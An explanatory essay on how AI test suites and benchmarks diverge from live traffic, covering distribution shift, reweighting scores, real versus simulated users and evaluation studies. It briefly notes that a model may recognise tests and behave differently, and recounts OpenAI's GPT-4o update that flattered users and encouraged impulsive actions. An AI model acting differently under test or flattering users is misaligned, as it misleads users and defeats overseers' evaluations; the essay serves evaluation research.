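# Why live use of AI systems differs from test suites, and how it shifts over time

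## What a test score estimates, and how live inputs can depart from it

Developers test an AI system before they release it. For a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives), they usually use a test suite, which is a fixed list of prompts and a set of rules for scoring the replies. A public test suite used to compare models is called a benchmark. After release, the system receives whatever its users type or paste. These inputs and the system's responses are its live traffic.

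An input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting. The writers of a test suite determine its distribution when they choose the prompts. Live traffic has a different distribution, which nobody chooses. A distribution shift is any difference between testing and use, whether in the inputs or in the correct answers to them.

If test examples and future examples are independent draws from the same distribution, the average error on the test is an unbiased estimate of the average future error. This is the textbook reason for trusting test scores in machine learning. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) sets out this reasoning but argues that large language models don't meet the condition, because the samples for training, evaluation and deployment do not come from one distribution. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*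 (2026) compares the datasets used to teach models to follow instructions with the prompts that users send, and finds that natural shifts between the two are correlated with worse performance after deployment. The evidence is limited because it is correlational and few public datasets record who sent a prompt and when.

### The failure rate as a weighted average

Let x stand for an input, P(x) for the share of inputs that are x, and f(x) for the chance that the system's response to x counts as a failure under the scoring rule. The failure rate over the distribution P is

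$$R(P)=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

The formula multiplies how common each kind of input is by how often the system fails on it, then adds up the products. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes it from the engineering of safety-critical software, where P is called the "operational profile" and the sum is the probability that a protective system fails to act when a plant needs it. In the simple version, a program either fails on an input or does not, so f(x) is 0 or 1. A chatbot can answer a question well and then badly a minute later, so its f(x) lies between 0 and 1.

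A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and how it is used. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because they ask for different things. Zhao cites earlier work in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the easier set, the model would answer about 87% correctly. If nine in ten resembled the harder set, it would answer about 59% correctly.

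The value of f, and therefore every failure rate, depends on the scoring procedure. Someone has to define what counts as a failure, and a person or a program has to apply that definition to each response. Human raters disagree with one another, and language models that act as judges favour long answers, answers in a certain position, and answers like their own.

### Stressing a system and estimating how often it fails

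In software engineering, *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which aims at justified confidence that the program is reliable. Debug testing can concentrate on inputs likely to expose defects, with little regard for how often users supply them. A reliability estimate depends on the pattern of use, so the test inputs behind it have to be drawn at random from that pattern.

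The two aims can lead to very different choices about what to fix. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Ranking these repairs by the number of bugs removed would favor the one that prevents fewer failures.

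Evaluators often use the same test suite to stress a language model in situations that will hardly ever arise and to help estimate how often it will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the industry's pre-release evaluations as a mix of synthetic, hand-written and real prompts that evaluators select for being difficult, severe or adversarial. That selection is useful for stress testing, but it makes the results a poor basis for the estimate.

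### One suite, two versions of a model

Suppose a test suite contains 20% everyday prompts, 30% specialist prompts and 50% adversarial prompts, which are written to make the model misbehave. In live traffic, the shares are 98%, 1.9% and 0.1%, respectively. The developer has a current model, A, and a candidate replacement, B.

| Kind of prompt | Share of suite | Share of live traffic | Version A fails on | Version B fails on |
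|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 20% | 98% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Specialist | 30% | 1.9% | 2% | 2% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 0.1% | 20% | 10% |
| **Average over the suite** | | | **10.6%** | **5.6%** |
| **Average over live traffic** | | | **0.156%** | **0.244%** |

For version A, the suite average is 0.20 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.50 × 20% = 10.62%. The live average is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.019 × 2% + 0.001 × 20% = 0.098% + 0.038% + 0.020% = 0.156%. The suite average is 68 times the live average. This gap alone would do no harm, because people expect worse results on hard tests.

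The suite score becomes misleading when the developer compares versions. Version B resists attacks better than version A but is slightly worse at ordinary requests. Its failure rate on the suite falls by nearly half, to 5.64%, while its failure rate among users rises by more than half, from 156 to 244 in every 100,000 responses. The two rates move in opposite directions because adversarial prompts account for 94% of version A's failures on the suite but only 13% in use, while everyday prompts account for 0.2% on the suite and 63% in use.

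This result doesn't settle whether the developer should keep version A, because R counts every failure equally. An adversarial failure might be instructions for a weapon, while an everyday failure might be a wrong date. A developer who replaces f(x) with an expected severity and redoes the sum may then prefer B. That choice depends on a judgement about harm, which the suite score of 5.64% does not include.

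Similar reversals occurred between OpenAI's own releases. Williams and colleagues compared the company's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which use real prompts that had earlier drawn misbehaviour from a model, with the rates they measured in ChatGPT traffic after each release. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe responses to these prompts on violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The test and live rates moved in the same direction in 16 of 27 such comparisons. Among the 13 in which the live rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they did so in 7, about as often as expected by chance.

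The choice of prompts probably does not explain all of these misses. The same researchers also had each new model write the next reply to ordinary past conversations, which they call deployment simulation. With these representative inputs, the forecast for violent wrongdoing got the direction of change right, which suggests that choosing hard prompts had caused the earlier error. The forecast for sexual content was still wrong, so that error had another cause, perhaps a difference between the test set-up and the live product, or a change in the traffic between the two releases.

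Public benchmarks have the same structure. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat a benchmark of n questions as a distribution with weight 1/n at each question's difficulty. The score is the model's average performance under those weights. Let W be the average distance the questions would have to move along the scale to turn the benchmark's mix of difficulties into the mix one cares about, and let L be the steepest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. The paper proves that if the true gap under the mix one cares about is larger than L × W, the benchmark cannot put the models in the wrong order, but this guarantee does not cover smaller gaps.

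Sun and colleagues then measured 25 popular benchmarks and found a W of at least 0.10 in ten of them. They compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty, which is a neutral default and does not describe what users ask. The result therefore shows how unevenly the benchmarks' questions are spread across difficulty levels, but not how far that spread differs from live use. Sun and colleagues also prove that a benchmark can miss progress altogether. If a model improves only within a band of difficulty that contains no questions, its score may not change, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

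*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. The researchers built 1,000-question test sets using four methods and repeated this 100 times. One method copied the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The choice of method changed scores, reversed the order of some pairs of models, and changed which model an evaluator would have selected.

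### Covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept drift

The terms for how live use differs from a test come from work on classifiers, which are programs that assign a label Y to an input X, such as "spam" to an email. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint probability P(X, Y), and takes its list of kinds from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). The joint probability can be written as P(X) × P(Y|X) or as P(Y) × P(X|Y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. For a chatbot, Y can stand for the right response, or for a fact about the request that the right response depends on.

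Covariate shift means that the inputs change in frequency while the right response to each stays the same:

$$P_{\text{test}}(X)\neq P_{\text{live}}(X),\qquad P_{\text{test}}(Y\mid X)=P_{\text{live}}(Y\mid X)$$

In the weeks before school exams, a chatbot receives more questions about quadratic equations. If the model is weaker at algebra than at recipes, its overall failure rate rises, even though the model and the correct answers have not changed.

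A shift in the frequency of outcomes, which the literature calls prior probability shift or label shift, runs the other way:

$$P_{\text{test}}(Y)\neq P_{\text{live}}(Y),\qquad P_{\text{test}}(X\mid Y)=P_{\text{live}}(X\mid Y)$$

A bank's support chatbot may have to decide whether a customer is reporting fraud. If 1% of messages normally report fraud, and "I don't recognise this charge" makes up 40% of fraud reports and 1% of all other messages, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that such a message is about fraud is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0099), or 29%. Then a gang steals a batch of card numbers, and fraud rises to 5% of messages. Victims word their reports the same way as before, but the chance is now 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.0095), or 68%. The chatbot was right to treat the message as a probable misunderstanding before the theft, but now it should block the card.

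Concept drift is a change over time in the right response to the same input:

$$P_{\text{test}}(Y\mid X)\neq P_{\text{live}}(Y\mid X)$$

The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change after an election. If users keep sending the same messages in the same proportions, a developer who monitors only the inputs won't notice that the answer has changed.

These definitions overlap. The bank's fraud wave changes P(Y|X) as well as P(Y), so by the formula alone it would count as concept drift, even though only the frequency of fraud has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that some changes fit the definitions of both covariate shift and prior probability shift, and removes the ambiguity by requiring P(X|Y) to change in covariate shift.

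*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which credits the notion of covariate shift to Shimodaira in 2000, notes that under its assumptions nobody can tell covariate shift from prior probability shift by the data alone. In the bank's logs, "I don't recognise this charge" rises from 1.39% of messages to 2.95%. The logs without labels are the same whether customers have only become more careful about reading their statements, in which case 29% of those messages still concern fraud, or fraud has become more common, in which case 68% do.

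It helps to know how the inputs come about. *Affinity Clustering Framework for Data Debiasing Using Pairwise Distribution Discrepancy* (2023) ties covariate shift to problems in which the input determines the label, as an equation determines its solution, and prior probability shift to problems in which the label leads to the input, as a theft leads to a complaint.

### Correcting a score with importance weights

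A developer who knows how live traffic differs from the suite can correct the suite score. Importance weighting multiplies each test result by the live frequency of its input over the test frequency:

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{live}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)},\qquad \sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\,w(x)\,f(x)=\sum_x P_{\text{live}}(x)\,f(x)=R(P_{\text{live}})$$

The test frequencies cancel, leaving the live failure rate. In the example, the weights are 0.98/0.20 = 4.9 for everyday prompts, 0.019/0.30 = 0.063 for specialist prompts and 0.001/0.50 = 0.002 for adversarial prompts. If the suite contains 10,000 prompts, version A fails on 2 of the 2,000 everyday prompts, 60 of the 3,000 specialist prompts and 1,000 of the 5,000 adversarial prompts. Its weighted failures add up to 9.8 + 3.8 + 2.0 = 15.6 in 10,000, or 0.156%, which is its live rate. For version B the sum is 19.6 + 3.8 + 1.0 = 24.4, or 0.244%.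 The weighted scores now rank the two versions in the same order as live use, and the developer did not need to run any new prompts.

Zhao notes that testers can deliberately test failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then reweight the results, so that one campaign can both find faults and estimate their frequency. Where prompts don't fall into clear categories, a program can estimate how probable each one is in either setting. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses weights based on such estimates to predict a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an old one.

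The correction makes the estimate less precise. Nearly two-thirds of version A's estimated live rate comes from two everyday failures, each with a weight of 4.9. If chance had produced one such failure instead of two, the estimate would be 0.107%, and with three it would be 0.205%, so the thousand adversarial failures do little to improve precision.

Weighting also rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the test suite. One is that the right response to each input has stayed the same, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as the common assumption of methods that estimate performance without new labels. If an election changes the prime minister, a test item whose answer key names the previous one is wrong whatever its weight. At the bank, weighting by message would count "I don't recognise this charge" more heavily but would still assume that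 29% of such messages concern fraud.

Another assumption is that every kind of live input occurs in the suite. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes this in its definition of a deployment-weighted score, requiring that whatever has a positive share in use also has a positive share in the test sample. Suppose that 2% of live messages are in Yoruba, that the suite has no Yoruba prompts, and that everyday prompts in the languages it does have make up 96% of traffic instead of 98%. The weight for Yoruba is then 0.02 divided by zero, which is undefined. The other kinds contribute 0.096% + 0.038% + 0.020% = 0.154% to the live failure rate, and Yoruba contributes 2% of its own failure rate, which is unknown. The true overall rate could be anywhere from 0.154% to 2.154%, and repeating the suite will not narrow that range.

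Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a lower bound on the error in estimating live risk when a kind of input occurs in testing, but very rarely. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of snowy trips in testing, δ their share in use, and L the difference between the car's failure rates with and without snow. Suppose two cars behave identically on dry roads, but only one is safe in snow. The chance that m random test trips include no snow is (1−ε)^m, and in that case an evaluator who sees only the car's behaviour cannot tell which car it is. Any method of estimating live risk must therefore be wrong by at least (δL/4)(1−ε)^m on average for one of the two. If snow occurs on one test trip in 100,000 but on every live trip, the failure rates differ by ten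 percentage points, and there are a thousand test trips, this minimum error is about 2.5 points. The bound describes a worst case and assumes that the evaluator has no access to live inputs.

The third assumption is that prompts of a given kind, such as "everyday prompts", are about as hard for the model in the suite as in live use. The weights work only if this holds. Zhao distinguishes a demand, such as a request to cancel a subscription, from the many ways of wording it. Zhao also cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of prompts without changing their meaning moved the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is extreme, and the experiment did not measure how often users write prompts in the bad formats. Still, a suite with the right share of cancellation requests can poorly predict how the model will handle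 real ones if all of its requests are in tidy English.

### Changes that resemble a shift in inputs

The failure rate can change because of a change in the input frequencies P, the system, or the standard for a good response. f depends on both the system and the standard. Developers who see only that complaints are rising may confuse these causes, which need different remedies.

A system prompt is the block of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. If a developer rewrites it so that the chatbot refuses medical questions more readily, users who send the same messages as before will get more unwarranted refusals. If x means the user's message, P is unchanged and f has changed, so the system has changed. If x means everything the model reads, including the system prompt, none of the old inputs ever occurs again, and the covariate shift is so complete that importance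 weighting can do nothing with the old results. Both definitions are consistent. Zhao counts the system prompt as part of the configuration under assessment, along with the model's weights, filters and document sources. This convention is more useful because it separates what the developer did from what the users did. The exception is when a firm tests a bare model that other companies build products on. Those companies write their own system prompts, so for the firm testing the model, the prompts are part of the inputs.

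The distinction is harder to draw in real logs than in theory. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates varied a good deal over a single model's life, and they warn that system prompt updates and other changes after release confound the comparison.

Adding a tool to an AI system changes the system at once and also changes its inputs. When a developer adds web search to a chatbot, the model begins to read web pages that no user wrote, and users begin to ask for things the chatbot could not have provided without search. A test suite that consists only of users' messages contains nothing like those web pages.

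A silent model update, in which the developer replaces the model behind an unchanged product name, changes only the system. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues that documented substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A fixed suite is better than live traffic for measuring such a change because its inputs never change. If the scoring also stays the same, a clear change in the suite's score must come from the system. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes its fixed evaluations as a way to follow progress and catch regressions on known problems from one model to the next.

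If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may memorize the expected replies. Its suite results then improve, although live traffic and the right answers have not changed and the model is no better on anything except the leaked items. Suppose that half of the 5,000 adversarial prompts in the example leak and version A learns to refuse all of them. Its failures on the suite drop from 1,062 to 562 and its score from 10.62% to 5.62%, which nearly matches version B's apparent gain. Its live failure rate stays at 0.156% unless users send the leaked prompts. Importance weighting cannot correct this, because even with the right weights, the results on leaked prompts no longer represent how the model handles other adversarial prompts.

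The scoring procedure can change as well. When a developer replaces the program that grades responses, the measured failure rate changes even though the users, the model and the world have not. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores for this reason before comparing them with those of later models.

### The argument that no fixed suite can certify live behaviour

Here, certifying a system means showing, at a stated level of confidence, that its live failure rate is below a stated limit. The argument that a fixed test suite cannot do this has seven premises.

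1. A suite samples the possible inputs and never exhausts them. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, put it in general form: no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults. OpenAI grants the same about its own models and describes its evaluations as proxies.
2. A suite score is evidence about the failure rate over the suite's own distribution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows by a short construction that it implies nothing further. Let all the harmful responses fall in some region of inputs that is almost absent from the test and makes up almost the whole of live use. The test comes out clean, and nearly every live response is harmful.
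3. To get from the suite to live use, an evaluator therefore needs a linking assumption: that the suite contains every kind of live input, that the evaluator knows the live frequencies, and that the system fails equally often on test prompts and on users' prompts of the same kind.
4. Before release nobody knows the live frequencies, and after release they keep changing, as do some of the right answers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that writing down a distribution does nothing to establish that future use will follow it.
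5. Part of the change is a response to the system itself. Users learn what it can do and ask for more, and attackers look for inputs on which it fails, so even a perfect record of past traffic may be a poor guide.
6. Some of the failures that matter most are too rare to appear in a suite of practical size.
7. A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, in which case f itself is not the same in testing and in use.

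The first three premises follow from logic and arithmetic and hold for any system with too many inputs to try, but they establish less than they seem to. Kaur's construction proves that a product can pass a test without a single failure and still be disastrous, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome. Live results can also be better than test results, as in the example, where version A fails 68 times less often in use than on the suite. The size of the gap depends on the remaining premises, which are empirical and matters of degree: how far users' prompts are from test prompts, how fast they change, how rare the serious failures are, and how often a model detects that it is being tested. If the inputs changed slowly and the model behaved the same way in both settings, a large sample of last month's traffic might be nearly as good as a certificate.

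Kaur concludes only that evaluators should say which claims a given result supports, not that such evaluations are worthless. Zhao gives an example of a claim that a test could support. A company would accept one version of a support chatbot for billing disputes only if, for a described population of customers, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of serious failures was below 2.5% (a figure invented for illustration). The decision would hold for a set period and would lapse if the service changed beyond stated limits. The population, the period and the limits on change state the linking assumption so that somebody can check it against the actual traffic.

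## How written test prompts differ from what users send

How closely a test suite's prompts match what users send depends largely on where those prompts come from. Many suites take questions from professional exams, such as medical licensing exams. An exam question includes every fact the candidate needs, asks one thing and has one agreed answer, so these suites over-represent complete, well-posed problems.

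Other suites use scenarios that experts write for the test. Experts can choose the subjects and agree on the answers in advance, but they also know which details matter and tend to include them. Their scenarios over-represent cases that professionals consider important and describe them in the order a professional would. Developers who need thousands of prompts often have a language model write them, which is cheap, but the prompts tend to be similar in length and style.

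Developers also collect prompts on which an earlier model failed. Such a suite over-represents known problems and can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts. It fails on about 100, and the developer turns those into a suite. If the same chatbot answers them again, it will fail on about one, so a replacement that is no better will seem to have fixed 99% of the failures. Real failures cluster on prompts that are hard for the model, which makes this apparent improvement smaller, but it disappears only if the old model fails on the collected prompts every time.

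Conversations are harder to write in advance than single questions. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises multi-turn benchmarks such as MT-Bench for using prewritten user messages, which make the conversations shallow and unnatural. The user's second message can't respond to what the model has just said.

### What recorded conversations contain

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave free use of chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to people who agreed to have their conversations released. They compared WildChat with earlier collections. Alpaca, Dolly and Open Assistant are used mainly to train models, but their prompts come from the same kinds of author as test prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M, like WildChat, records real users' conversations.

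| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Average prompt (tokens) | Turns per conversation | Languages | User turns flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | A crowd of contributors | 33 | 2.3 | 11 | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot users | 70 | 2.0 | 65 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Chatbot users | 296 | 2.5 | 68 | 6.05% |

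WildChat's prompts are on average 15 times as long as Alpaca's, but that average is a poor guide to a typical message. The spread around it is about 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than five times the average, so there must be a few very long messages, presumably pasted documents, among many short ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user worked on a single task over four or more turns. These users typed an average of 150 words per conversation, or about 21 per message, which leaves little room for the background that an exam question would supply.

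Users also write less clearly than test authors. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points to ambiguous requests in WildChat and to messages that switch languages. In WildChat, 53% of turns are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian.

Users also have different purposes from examiners. When Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on a sample of 1,000 conversations, it labelled 61.9% of the English opening messages as help with writing, 6.3% as factual questions and 6.1% as mathematical reasoning. Facts and mathematics are the easiest subjects to test because the answers are easy to mark, whereas nobody can write an answer key for a request to improve the tone of a cover letter.

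Most user conversations are short. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat to test newer OpenAI models. About 67% had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A test author has no reason to include that many greetings, but in live use they lower the failure rate because almost no model gets them wrong.

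Written prompts still resemble some of what users send, however. Zhao and colleagues mapped 10,000 opening prompts from each collection, placing prompts with similar meanings close together. WildChat covered nearly all the area that the other collections covered, and more. If the map is accurate, most written prompts are ones a user might well send, and a suite misrepresents real use mainly in how often each kind of prompt occurs and which kinds it omits.

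WildChat's users selected themselves. They found a free service on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and agreed to have their conversations published. People with a confidential problem may have stayed away, but many others apparently did not mind sharing sensitive material, since a moderation tool flagged 6% of user turns, nine in ten of those for sexual content. Collections of real traffic can also differ considerably. *WildVis* (2024) found clusters of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of activity that does not look like conversation, so it uses only the data from before September 2024. WildChat is still a usable stand-in for some purposes, as Sheahan and Carroll found that failure rates measured on it were, on average,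 within a factor of three or four of those in ChatGPT.

### A medical experiment with human users

Comparing test prompts with users' prompts shows that they differ, but not how much the difference matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the effect of this difference in a randomised experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

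The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own, then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Each group gave 600 responses.

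The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
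| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

Participants with a language model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in about 69% when they depended on what a participant told them. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one participant who reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out details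 of their severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. The models also caused some of the loss of information. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came after the model replied and was larger, at 34 points or more compared with 26 for the first. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34% correct, so participants were hardly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

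Making a test suite's prompts as vague and incomplete as real messages would probably reveal the first loss. The suite would still miss the second if it scored the model's reply and not what the person did next.

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA benchmark, chosen to match the conditions in the study's ten scenarios. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of the participants who used them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

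The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain may describe it better or worse than someone who has just read about it. The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and the models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people would do better with them. Later studies have examined related questions but have not repeated the experiment. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), experts rated the models' communication skills in twelve of the original conversations. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), adults in the United States were offered either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an assistant that led them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Users of the structured assistants more often felt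 prepared, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. This fits the idea that a system can draw out what users omit, although feeling prepared is a weaker outcome than reaching the right answer.

Artificial tests can understate how well a system performs. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that a health feature OpenAI launched in January 2026 recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argued in response that much of such a failure rate can come from the test. Across 17 scenarios, five models scored 6.4 points higher on messages written as a patient might write them than on the rigid original format. In one asthma case, three models scored between 0% and 24% when they had to choose a lettered option and 100% when they could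 answer freely.

The same reply also contains a contrary result. On the four cases behind the 51.6% figure, the error rate was 17% with the original format, 21% with a natural message that still required a letter as the answer, and 50% with free answers. The form of the answer affected the error rate on these cases much more than natural wording did. Every free answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care, which the markers placed one level too low. More realistic prompts can't settle whether that is a dangerous mistake, because that is a question about scoring.

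### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues also tried this, giving GPT-4o a scenario and telling it to consult each of the three models as a patient without medical knowledge, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients chose either all correctly or all wrongly, whereas people varied.

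The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. For the level of care, a simulated score ten points higher corresponded to a human score only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, the two scores were unrelated.

Simulated users seem to be easier to talk to than real ones. Liu and colleagues had seven simulators attempt the same tasks as the real users in their 1,000 conversations. Simulators running on general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation, while the real users wrote 150. They also gave more positive feedback and disclosed more about their circumstances, and most made fewer grammatical mistakes. UserLM, a model trained on WildChat to write users' messages, wrote only 90 words per conversation and made slightly more grammatical mistakes than the real users.

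*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. The study kept the agent and the 165 tasks but replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. The people gave information bit by bit and pushed back when the agent made mistakes. The simulators tended to give everything at the start and to change course quietly after an error, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and UserLM, which was trained to write like a user, still did not behave much like the human customers, scoring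 only 62.0.

The index overstates the problem for an evaluator who cares only about success rates. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared how often the agent succeeded with simulators and with people. The simulator closest to people on this measure differed from them by about 10 percentage points on average, while groups of people differed from each other by about 8. The people in this experiment were paid to play customers from written instructions, so real customers may differ more.

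*SimulatorArena* is more favourable, describing simulators as an effective, low-cost substitute for people. The disagreement may partly result from the researchers' choice of simulators and tasks. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that simulators given a profile of a particular user agree better with human evaluations. Developers are also starting to base simulators' behaviour on recorded conversations. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, describes simulated patients whose first message discloses little, some or all of their case, with probabilities drawn from 10,965 real health conversations. This addresses the first of the losses that Bean and colleagues found. It would be harder to build a simulator that also misjudges advice as people do.

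### Long conversations

Most written prompts test a model's first reply. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a chatbot that correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, but after many messages gives an answer the safeguards should have prevented. That chatbot would pass a test suite that contains only the first mention.

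OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* later reported the company's claim that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new measures to detect risk that emerges gradually.

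Long conversations make up a much larger share of turns than of conversations. In WildChat, only 3.7% of conversations go beyond ten turns. Each of those has at least eleven turns, while the average conversation has about 2.5, so together they hold at least 0.037 × 11 / 2.5, or 16%, of all turns. An evaluator who samples conversations and checks one reply in each will see far fewer long conversations than one who samples replies.

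### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Testing on live users avoids unrepresentative prompts but can still miss problems, as a failure at OpenAI in April 2025 shows. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before the release. Fixed suites covered general behaviour and skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests concentrated on malicious users, and experienced staff talked to the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The suite results looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.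 Some of the experienced staff thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

The A/B test used real users' messages, so its inputs were close to the live distribution and P(x) in the failure rate formula was nearly right. It scored replies by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often like flattery, so a flattering reply could count as a success, which made f(x) wrong. A larger sample of users would have made the measurement more precise without correcting this error.

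The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the flattery. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a flattering model was likely to score well.

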